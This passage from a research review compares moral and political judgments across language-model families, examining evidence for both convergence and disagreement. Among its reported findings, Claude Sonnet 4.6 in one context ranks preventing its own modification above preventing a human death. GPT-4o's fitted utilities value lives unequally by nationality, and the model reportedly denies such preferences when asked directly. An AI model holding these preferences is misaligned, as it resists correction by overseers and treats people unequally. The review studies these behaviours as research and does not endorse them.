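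Anyone could determine whether disagreement on the Moral Machine shrinks in larger and newer models, because Takemoto has published all nine AMCEs for every model. The distances between models can be calculated from these values.

### Closer to people on one question, further on another

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) reports scores that allow a small comparison of this kind. The researchers asked 15 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, how strongly they agreed with statements from a psychological scale of utilitarian attitudes, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They averaged the answers over six versions of the instructions, some with the numbering reversed, to cancel any tendency to choose high or low numbers.

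The scale has two parts. Impartial beneficence is the view that people should do the most good for everyone, even if it requires personal sacrifice, such as giving away money they don't need. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm some people for a greater good. The table compares five small models (Falcon 7B, Gemma 1.1 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B) with four large ones (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B). The instrumental harm figures leave out Falcon 7B and Llama 3 8B because their answers were too inconsistent.

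| | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence: range of scores (people: 3.65) | 5.37–6.14 | 3.13–4.01 |
| Beneficence: average gap from people | 2.03 | 0.35 |
| Beneficence: average gap between two models | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Harm: range of scores (people: 3.31) | 2.42–3.72 | 1.53–2.97 |
| Harm: average gap from people | 0.46 | 1.17 |
| Harm: average gap between two models | 0.87 | 0.72 |

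On beneficence, the large models were much closer to people than the small models were, but slightly further from each other. On harm, they were further from people and slightly closer to each other. With so few models, the small changes in the gaps between models mean little, but the results do show that distance from people can change a lot without a similar change in disagreement between models. Gemini 1.0 Pro, whose size Google hasn't disclosed, scored 5.82 on beneficence and would greatly widen the spread among the large models if it counted as one.

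The footbridge case is about instrumental harm. Among the four large models, Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected instrumental harm most strongly (1.53) and Claude 3 Opus least strongly (2.97). Yet in Madur's later study, Gemini permitted the push and Claude didn't. This isn't clear evidence of a reversal, because rating general statements differs from judging one dilemma, and the models also differ in size. But it does suggest that newer versions can replace one disagreement with another.

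### Moving away from people

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend to Takemoto's, with more capable models differing more from people. He used moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with colleagues and which is also the source of some of Madur's scenarios. The theory originally covered care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and Kirgis used a version that adds liberty. In American surveys, liberals put more weight on care and fairness than on the other three original concerns, while conservatives weigh all five more equally.

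Kirgis gave 21 models from six developers 116 one-sentence descriptions of behavior that other researchers had already shown to a representative sample of Americans. Most describe an act that mainly violates one moral foundation, such as loyalty (an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year) or authority (a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders). A few describe an act that breaks only a social convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong).

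On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty. Only the Grok and Llama models judged breaches of convention at least as harshly as people did. The others rated them at about zero.

To compare whole models, Kirgis used principal component analysis, which reduces many scores to the few dimensions along which models vary most. Models from the same developer tended to score similarly on these dimensions, and OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo formed a separate group. The first dimension mostly reflected attitudes to loyalty, and the second mostly separated models that emphasized sanctity from those that emphasized fairness and liberty.

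For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Kirgis writes in his abstract that models also differ more from one another as capability increases, but his results support this less well. The models moved in broadly the same direction, toward care, fairness and liberty and away from loyalty and authority, so the angle between their departures in the formula above was probably small.

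Families moving in the same direction can still grow apart if some move further than others. The more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had moved a long way from the human average, while the Llama, DeepSeek and Grok models were still closer to it, which would widen the gap between the two groups. But Kirgis doesn't report the distance between developers at different levels of capability, so his data show that families moved away from the human average together, but not whether they also moved apart from each other.

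The evidence is also thin. Kirgis tested only two models each from DeepSeek and xAI, most scores are averages of ten answers, and the human figures come from a single survey. He calls the findings preliminary. His comparison does not separate the effects of size, version and reasoning, since the six OpenAI models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the reasoning model o3-mini. Of the models he tested, the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 come closest to isolating size. Most of the acts the models rated are simple violations rather than dilemmas, so two models can rate an act differently while agreeing that it is wrong.

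Kirgis and Takemoto can both be right, because larger models may come closer to people in how they weigh the number of lives and still give disloyalty less weight than people do. The human samples also differ, since the Moral Machine's was international and Kirgis's was American.

### Size and political lean

Gurgurov and colleagues' multilingual study isolates the effect of size better. They gave the Political Compass Test in 14 languages to seven open models: two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse (a multilingual family from Cohere), and three sizes of Qwen3. In each language, they asked every question with 11 different introductions, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition".

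In all three families, the larger models were further to the left and more libertarian. Most also gave more similar answers across languages. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Aya model's positions were scattered over several quadrants of the compass, while the 32-billion-parameter version's were tightly clustered in the left-libertarian quadrant for nearly all languages. In Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian, the shift was weaker or went the other way.

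Missing answers could explain part of the shift, because a model that skips questions may end up nearer the center. The smaller Llama failed to give a usable answer to Russian questions about three times as often as the larger one. But the Qwen models answered almost everything at every size and still shifted in the same direction.

One result seems to contradict the tighter clustering. Of the 91 pairs of languages, the number with significantly different positions on the social axis rose from 28 to 53 between the two Aya models and from 19 to 31 between the two Llamas. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that larger models develop more distinct political views in each language. A simpler explanation is that a larger model's answers may vary less across the 11 introductions, so a smaller gap between two languages is enough to be statistically significant.

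Other studies found a stronger lean in larger models. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) matched models with German parties using the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting-advice questionnaire, and found that larger models favored left-leaning parties more. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), the largest Llama and Qwen models assigned more negative sentiment to mentions of right-wing politicians than smaller models from the same families did.

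A shared shift to the left probably brings families closer on average, but none of these results measures the distance between families. In Gurgurov and colleagues' study, the variance that fell was between one model's answers in different languages. Families with a similar lean can still disagree on particular issues, as when GPT and Claude took opposite sides on the minimum wage. Since English answers were among the most left-libertarian, tests in English alone may make large models from different families look more alike than they are in other languages.

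### Agreement among more capable models

Machidon and colleagues come closest to comparing disagreement at two levels of capability. Besides the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT models, they tested four weaker open ones: Gemma with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and two Slovene-language models built on Gemma, called GaMS. The table shows how much the models in each group agreed on the grounds for their judgments. The first two rows give the overlap in the principles they chose, and the other two the share of pairs that picked the same reason.

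| Type of reason | Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT | Gemma and GaMS |
|---|---|---|
| Principles in cases of everyday wrongs | 0.687 | 0.566 |
| Principles in cases about duties and excuses | 0.478 | 0.297 |
| Main reason for accepting or rejecting an excuse | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| Reason in cases about justice | 0.760 | 0.573 |

Models from three competing companies agreed with each other more than four models with a common ancestor did, so capability seems to have mattered more here than shared origins. But some of the weaker models' disagreement was probably error. When asked which of two outcomes was better for overall welfare, the smaller Gemma matched the human majority on only 50.5% of items, about the same as guessing, while the larger Gemma matched it on 87.9%. Size didn't always help, as overall agreement with people was 79.9% for the smaller GaMS model and 80.0% for the larger.

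Models that make fewer mistakes will agree more on clear cases like these, whatever their values. Contested cases have no accepted answer to converge on, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

Tests of knowledge offer a partial substitute, because they show whether models also converge on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Pairs of more accurate models did so more often, as did pairs from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that excludes the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

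Whatever makes models share mistakes, such as overlapping training data, could also make them agree on moral questions with no right answer. But developers deliberately shape how their models handle moral and political requests, while differences in factual errors are unintended. Those deliberate choices could keep model families disagreeing on moral questions even as their knowledge converges.

Models' reasons do seem to change in a common direction as capability increases. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models from several families 640 trolley problems and sorted their reasons into 16 types, such as saving the most lives (consequentialist) and treating everyone equally (deontological). They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

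Across all the problems, capability had no significant correlation with the balance between consequentialist and deontological reasons (−0.23). But more capable models gave more consequentialist reasons in problems where one group was larger, and more deontological reasons where the groups were equal. This trend is weaker evidence than it appears, because the reported significance test compares the two kinds of problems and doesn't test whether the difference between them grows with capability. Two models could also follow the trend and still save different people, because it concerns only the reasons they give.

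In their 2023 survey, Scherrer and colleagues counted two models as strongly disagreeing on a scenario if each chose a different action with at least 75% probability. On two of the ambiguous scenarios they describe, GPT-4 strongly disagreed with PaLM 2 and both Claude models, which all agreed with each other. Counting such cases for small and large models, and again for successive versions, would directly test whether strong disagreements between families become rarer.

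Most of the evidence on size comes from models released between 2023 and 2025. The newest models Kirgis tested were Gemini 2.5, Grok 3 and Llama 4, and the newest that Gurgurov and colleagues tested were the Qwen3 models. Madur's study includes models from 2026, but it varied only reasoning, not model size.

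## How disagreement fits with reported convergence of values

Two studies appear to contradict the evidence that model families disagree. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities fitted to models' choices grow more alike as models become more capable, and Huang and colleagues found almost identical value profiles in ten models from ten developers.

Some of the same models appear in both the findings of convergence and the findings of disagreement. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B are among the four most capable models in Mazeika and colleagues' comparison, the group in which similarity is generally highest. Yet in one of the comparisons in Dickerson and colleagues' kidney experiment, they chose opposite patients every time. Grok 4's value profile correlates at 0.99 or higher with those of Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when Zhang and colleagues tested the same three models on requests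 that force a choice between values, Grok 4 was one of the two most frequent outliers. Both findings can therefore hold for the same generation of models, and even for the same pair.

### Utilities that grow alike

Mazeika and colleagues presented each choice between two outcomes 20 times, ten times in each order. After fitting utilities to their 500 outcomes, they ranked 21 models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and calculated the cosine similarity between the utilities of every pair of models. Models with high scores had more similar utilities than models with low scores. They also grouped each model with the four models with the closest scores and measured how much utilities varied within the group. Utilities varied less in groups with higher scores (a correlation of −0.976).

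That correlation makes the trend look firmer than it is. Neighboring groups share most of their members, so the variation changes smoothly from one group to the next even if individual models are erratic. The comparison also covers only GPT, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. It leaves out Claude, Gemini and Grok, which often differed from the other families in the studies of dilemmas, requests and political questions.

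Noise could produce some of the convergence too. Weaker models choose less consistently, so their fitted utilities contain more error. As a baseline, the researchers fitted utilities to purely random answers, and these predicted 50.3% of the choices held back for testing, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o. Error weakens a correlation in a known way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

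Here, reliability is the share of the variation in a model's list that isn't error. Cosine similarity behaves the same way if both lists average zero. Suppose the underlying utilities of two families always correlate at 0.9. If both lists have a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation is 0.27, and if both have a reliability of 0.95, it is about 0.86. The measured utilities would converge even though the underlying ones did not. Takemoto left a similar question open about his scaling law for the Moral Machine.

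Many of the 500 outcomes are also easy to rank, including receiving $10, receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. Two competent models will barely disagree about the asteroid, but cosine similarity gives it much more weight than it gives a contested outcome such as a national carbon tax, which models may place near the middle of the utility scale.

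Mazeika and colleagues examined politics separately, using 150 proposals for American policy. They compared the models' preferences with those of more than 30 politicians and party averages, which they simulated with Llama 3.3 70B. On a plot of the two main dimensions of variation, most of the models form a tight cluster. But the plot also includes Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, so the cluster shows only that the models differ from each other less than American politicians do. Two models in the cluster could still take opposite sides on particular policies, as GPT and Claude did in *PoliticsBench*.

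Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the convergence comes from pre-training, in which models from different companies learn from overlapping collections of text, while Huang and colleagues credit alignment training, which is part of post-training. Neither team reports comparing the same models before and after post-training, which would be the obvious way to test these explanations.

Whether the convergence comes from shared data or something else, a developer can probably undo it by training its models to choose differently. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised the share of those preferences it matched from 73.2% to 90.6%.

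### Ten models with one profile

Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 write the options for their questions, each expressing one of ten values. In one question, a mother says her former partner plans to take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house, which breaks an agreement to discuss such introductions first. The options are to insist on being consulted about all future plans, propose a meeting to revisit the agreement, focus on how much the child will enjoy the visit, or remind the father of the family's traditions. Most advisers would probably suggest the meeting. If most questions have one option that is better advice than the others, models can agree on it without sharing the same values. The models' value profiles would then partly reflect which values are easiest to turn into sensible advice.

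The human results fit this explanation. The average profile of the 47 participants correlated at 0.99 with the models' average profile, even though the participants' individual profiles differed widely.

Error accounts for some of this variation. If someone chooses a value in 10% of 107 answers, that rate has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 107), or about 2.9 percentage points, which is about 12 times the standard error for a model that answered all 15,000 questions. When the researchers repeated a few scenarios with the options reordered, people gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time. But error alone is unlikely to produce correlations as negative as −0.79, so people probably do differ much more than the models.

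The Pearson correlation also does not reflect how strongly a model favors its preferred values. Suppose model A chooses each of five values 14% of the time and each of the other five 6% of the time, while model B chooses the same two groups 18% and 2% of the time. Their profiles correlate at exactly 1, but each of the ten shares differs by four points, so the models must choose different options on at least 20% of questions. This probably matters little for comparisons between the models, because their actual profiles are similar, but it matters more for the comparison with people, because the models had higher absolute scores than people.

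Averaging over questions can hide much more disagreement than this, as the honesty and loyalty example at the start showed. The same can happen with four options. Suppose both models choose the most popular kind of option 40% of the time and the others 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. If each model's choice depends on details that don't affect the other's, they choose the same option on

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

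or 30% of questions, and their profiles are still the same. This is an illustration and not an estimate for real models, which respond to many of the same details. Huang and colleagues have published their raw results, so anyone can count how often two of the ten models chose the same option.

The models were less alike when they described their own values. Huang and colleagues also gave them a standard questionnaire in which respondents rate how much they resemble 40 short portraits of people. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers had an average correlation of 0.70 with the other models' answers, while the other models all correlated above 0.85 with one another. Translating the questionnaire into Chinese hardly changed any model's results (correlations of 0.954 to 0.991 with the English version).

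Gemini's self-description on the questionnaire made it the one clear outlier among the ten models, but no model was a clear outlier in the advice it gave in the scenarios. Questionnaire scores correlated with scenario choices at only 0.32 across the models, compared with 0.41 for people. The questionnaire scores also varied more with the wording of the prompt than the scenario choices did. Whether a study finds an outlier can therefore depend on which measure it uses.

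### Close calls between similar utilities

Fitted utilities hide less than value profiles, because they give every outcome its own number. They can still hide disagreements about close pairs, and a simple calculation shows how often. Suppose the utilities in each model are normally distributed around zero and the two models' utilities have a correlation of r. For a random pair of outcomes, the chance that the models rank them in opposite orders is

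arccos(r) / π

which is about 14% for a correlation of 0.9. The chance is much higher if one model barely prefers either outcome. Let g be the difference between the two utilities in the first model, measured in standard deviations of all such differences. The chance that the second model has the opposite preference is then

Φ( −r × g / √(1 − r²) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the results for three correlations. It is an illustration, not a measurement of any real models.

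| Difference in the first model | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair of outcomes | 25% | 14% | 5% |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 46% | 42% | 24% |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 40% | 30% | 4% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 31% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the models agree only about half the time on pairs with the narrowest differences, but almost always on pairs with wide ones. Under these assumptions, only about 8% of random pairs differ by less than 0.1 standard deviations in the first model. Random sampling therefore rarely produces the close calls that researchers look for when they write hard dilemmas.

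The table also shows that close calls can explain only some kinds of disagreement. If two models' utilities correlated at 0.99, they would hardly ever disagree about a pair that one of them separated by half a standard deviation. A strong disagreement over such a pair would mean that the utilities were less alike than the correlation suggests, or that they didn't cover whatever the models disagreed about.

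### Exchange rates between lives

The same method that found convergence can also show large differences. In Mazeika and colleagues' exchange-rate experiments, each outcome is a quantity N of some good X, such as lives saved in a particular country. For each good, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

and calculated what quantity of one good has the same utility as a given quantity of another. By this measure, GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life, and it valued American lives less than Chinese lives and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks it directly.

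Exchange rates magnify small differences in utility. If the curves for two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is

exp( (b₁ − b₂) / a )

Two models could have very similar utilities but very different exchange rates between lives in different countries, especially if neither responds much to the number of lives. Suppose a model's utilities for equal numbers of lives in two countries differ by 0.2, and the slope of utility against the natural log of the number of lives is 0.1. Saving ten times as many people then adds only 0.23 to the utility, and the exchange rate is e², or about 7.4 lives for one. If the slope were 0.2, the rate would be about 2.7 to one, and a model with no difference between the countries would have a rate of one to one. On a scale where the 500 outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, a difference of 0.2 on a few outcomes would barely affect the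 correlation between models.

In 2025, an informal replication applied the method to newer models, varying the race, sex and immigration status of people saved from terminal illness. Grok 4 Fast was the only model that valued every race and both sexes roughly equally. The Claude models valued almost all the groups unequally. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two DeepSeek models and Kimi K2 valued most groups more equally but valued a few, including white people, much less. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano had a different pattern again, so GPT-5 was more like the Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi models than like its own smaller versions.

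The replication also suggests that some of these differences come from how models react to wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave "undocumented immigrants" the highest value of any immigration category and "illegal aliens" one of the lowest, although both terms refer to the same people. Grok's more equal rates could come from deliberate training on equality or from a weaker response to charged language, and no work published so far settles which.

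### The objection about news

Critics argue that these questions don't require a model to trade lives, because the prompt describes two observations about the world and asks which implied state of the world the model would prefer. A model can read this as a choice between two pieces of news. News that doctors have saved an American from malaria also implies that an American caught malaria, which is unusual and may suggest an outbreak. A model can therefore prefer the news that they saved a Nigerian without valuing Nigerian lives more.

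One critic reran the experiment with a prompt in which each option listed who would be saved and who would die. The order of the countries in that comparison stayed the same, but GPT-4o's rate fell from about 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life to about 1.7.

The researchers replied that they had meant the model to compare states of the world, so a prompt that specifies a trade describes different states and should produce different utilities. They also said that exchange rates come much closer to one to one when the model reasons before answering, and they compared this to the difference between quick and considered judgment in people. On this account, a model has no single set of utilities, and the result depends partly on how much it reasons before answering.

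This reply weakens the claim of convergence as well as the exchange rates. In the conference version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that different models' utilities are "not perfectly comparable", because each model's answers may reflect a different assumed starting point. If one model's starting point included a cure for cancer, its utility for news of a cure would be low. They report little distortion in practice, but say that a common starting point could strengthen their analysis of convergence in particular.

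If reasoning moves every family's exchange rates toward one to one, it should also bring the families closer together on this question, but it may not do so on others. When the five models in Madur's study reasoned before answering, their overall agreement hardly changed, although it rose somewhat on the 21 disputed scenarios.

### Rankings of people, companies and countries

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* extends the method to 2026 models. It shows results for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the center also evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models choose between prominent people, companies or countries. Some questions ask which one the model trusts more to do the right thing, or whose growing influence it would welcome more.

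Each model gives a brief reason before choosing, and sees every pair in both orders. The Center for AI Safety converts the wins into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, so a model that rates one country 100 points above another should choose the higher-rated one about 64% of the time.

The design has several weaknesses for comparing families. The models run with thinking mode off, and each model answers each question only once per order, so a chance answer can look like a preference. Refusals don't count for either side, so if one family refuses more of the comparisons between controversial people, its ranking will depend more on the remaining pairs. The questions also measure whom a model favors, which is only loosely related to how it judges moral dilemmas.

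The Center for AI Safety publishes the result of every pair as well as the rankings. Anyone can therefore compare two models' rankings and count how often those models chose different sides, without needing new questions.

### One model in five contexts

A model's utilities can also change with the task, even when it is given the same choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices in five contexts: with no task, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Two of the models were from Llama and one each from Qwen, Mistral and Claude. Each could reason at some length before choosing.

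The researchers fitted utilities to 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, gains and losses of money, animals saved and changes to the AI itself. Each model's overall ranking was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Yet 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. World events such as nuclear war stayed in much the same order, while outcomes involving animals and human lives moved more. In the average model, the two contexts that differed most on human lives had a rank correlation of only 0.71.

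This is a measured example of the pattern in the table of close calls. If the utilities were normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.96 would mean that about 9% of random pairs changed order, mostly close ones. The differences here are between one model's answers in different contexts, but a similar correlation between two model families would leave at least as much room for disagreement.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context. While writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions while writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. Comparing Claude with another family on this question could therefore give opposite results depending on the task.

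Trhlik and colleagues also report that the ratio between two outcomes' utilities typically differed by a factor of 2.47 between the contexts where it was highest and lowest. They call this ratio an exchange rate, but it differs from the rates that Mazeika and colleagues calculated. Because "no change" is zero on the utility scale, the ratio can become very large when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. It also can't be read as a number of lives or dollars unless utility rises in proportion to the quantity. Comparing the highest and lowest of five contexts also exaggerates the variation. The typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55.

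In a separate experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture or is more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context significantly affected the choices in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. In some contexts, all five models shifted in the same direction, favoring Global South countries more in the video script and Global North countries more when they had no task. A shift shared by all the models changes their averages without creating a gap between them.

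The ranking of models can also change with context. Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write texts on 100 topics and scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. For every trait, the order of the models varied across the five contexts. But scores typically differed from the baseline by only 0.3 percentage points, so small changes in the writing could easily reorder the models.

### Preferences and conduct

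Utilities describe choices between outcomes, and a model may not act on them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models worked harder for outcomes they preferred. The models included DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and two from Qwen. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities to each model's choices. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

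They then gave the models four kinds of writing task: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. They told each model that if its text won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three language models judged the two texts without seeing the promises.

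The texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is no better than chance. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The judges could detect better work, since texts written under direct instructions to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons. Texts from models told they were "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2%.

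This result means similar utilities don't guarantee similar conduct, but the experiment tested only one kind of conduct. A model that writes equally well for any decent cause may be doing what its developer trained it to do. In three of the four sets of outcomes, even the low-ranked options were good deeds, such as saving people or animals. The models' writing did respond to consequences when these were bad enough. When Zhou and Ackerman tied success to a harmful cause, the texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts that had no cause attached.

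Other kinds of behavior follow preferences more closely. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Advice and refusals are closer to moral verdicts than the quality of an essay is. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in answer to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. Those questions were hypothetical, and a model might act differently if its answer had real consequences.

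A more basic problem is that a utility for an outcome leaves out how the outcome comes about. The switch and footbridge cases have the same outcome in lives, so its utility can't represent a duty not to push the stranger. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that utilities can express such duties only awkwardly, by assigning infinite values. Two model families could have identical utilities for how many people live and still disagree about whether pushing the stranger is wrong.

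The same applies to many of the requests in Zhang and colleagues' study, since a model can refuse because of a rule even if it values the likely outcomes the same way other models do. Huang and colleagues' questions come closer to measuring conduct because they ask what someone should do. But all four options are advice and the model has to pick one, so a family that differs mainly in what it refuses would look like the others on this test.

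### Weighing the explanations

Differences in the cases tested probably explain much of the contrast between studies that find convergence and those that find disagreement. Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes differ hugely in value, and many of Huang and colleagues' questions seem to have a sensible default answer. Studies that find disagreement tend to use cases that divide people, or keep the cases that divide models. In the kidney experiment, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B chose the same patient when one was 32 and the other 90, but split completely on one comparison of two 32-year-olds. The models and method were the same, so the cases must explain the difference.

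Close calls would explain why the choice of items matters so much, but the evidence for them is less direct. None of the experiments on dilemmas raised the stakes step by step to see whether a small change would make two disagreeing models agree. Some disagreements also seem too stable to be close calls, such as DeepSeek's on minority rights in China, which persisted across four alternative ways of asking.

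Averaging explains why near-identical value profiles are little guide to individual verdicts, but it can't cause a disagreement. This explanation also applies less to fitted utilities, which are compared across models outcome by outcome. The distinction between outcomes and conduct matters most for refusals and for cases like the footbridge, where the act itself is at issue. It can't explain the kidney results, because both patients need the same operation and the model chooses between them directly.

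Model generation explains little of the contrast, because GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro appear both in studies that found disagreement and in studies that found convergence. It may still matter to the long-term trend. Noise also explains the disagreement poorly, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models disagreed with each other much more often than with themselves. Noise better explains part of the convergence, since less noise in larger models would make their utilities look more alike.

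### Scoring the same items both ways

A direct test would calculate both verdict agreement and value similarity from the same models' answers to the same items. The items should range from easy to contested, as judged by people. The test should include at least two models of similar capability from each developer, and two successive versions of one of them.

Every item would need several wordings, both orders of the options, and repeated answers. The repeats make it possible to remove chance from the comparison. If two models choose the first option with probabilities p and q, they disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Each would disagree with itself on a second attempt with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two from the disagreement between the models leaves

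(p − q)²

If one model chooses the first option 90% of the time and another chooses it 20% of the time, their excess disagreement is 0.49. For two models at 54% and 46%, it is less than 0.01, even though they give different answers about half the time.

The researchers would then turn the options of each dilemma into written outcomes, mix them with outcomes like those of Mazeika and colleagues, and fit utilities. They would need two versions of each dilemma's outcomes, one describing only who lives and dies, and one also describing the act. They would also need to present some of the same conflicts to the models as ordinary requests, with the option to refuse. Each explanation predicts a different result for these tests.

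| Explanation | What the test would find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Different items | Verdicts and utilities both agree on easy items and both diverge on contested ones |
| Averaging | Profiles match closely, but verdicts on the same items often differ |
| Close calls | Disagreements occur where fitted utilities are close, and end after a small change in the stakes |
| Outcomes against conduct | Models agree on who should live but differ when the outcome includes the act, or when they can refuse |
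| Model generation | Excess disagreement falls from older to newer versions on the same items |
| Noise | Excess disagreement is close to zero |

Several explanations could be right at once, and the test would measure how much each contributes. For example, if models from two developers had an excess disagreement of 0.20 on contested items overall but only 0.05 after excluding close calls, most of that disagreement would come from narrow preferences.

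Researchers could run parts of this test on existing data. Huang and colleagues' raw results would show how often models with nearly identical profiles choose the same advice. Trhlik and colleagues have released more than 1.2 million choices by five models, with repeats in both orders, so researchers could also use them to correct for chance. But the five models come from only four developers. The only two from the same developer are Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the developer from that of size.
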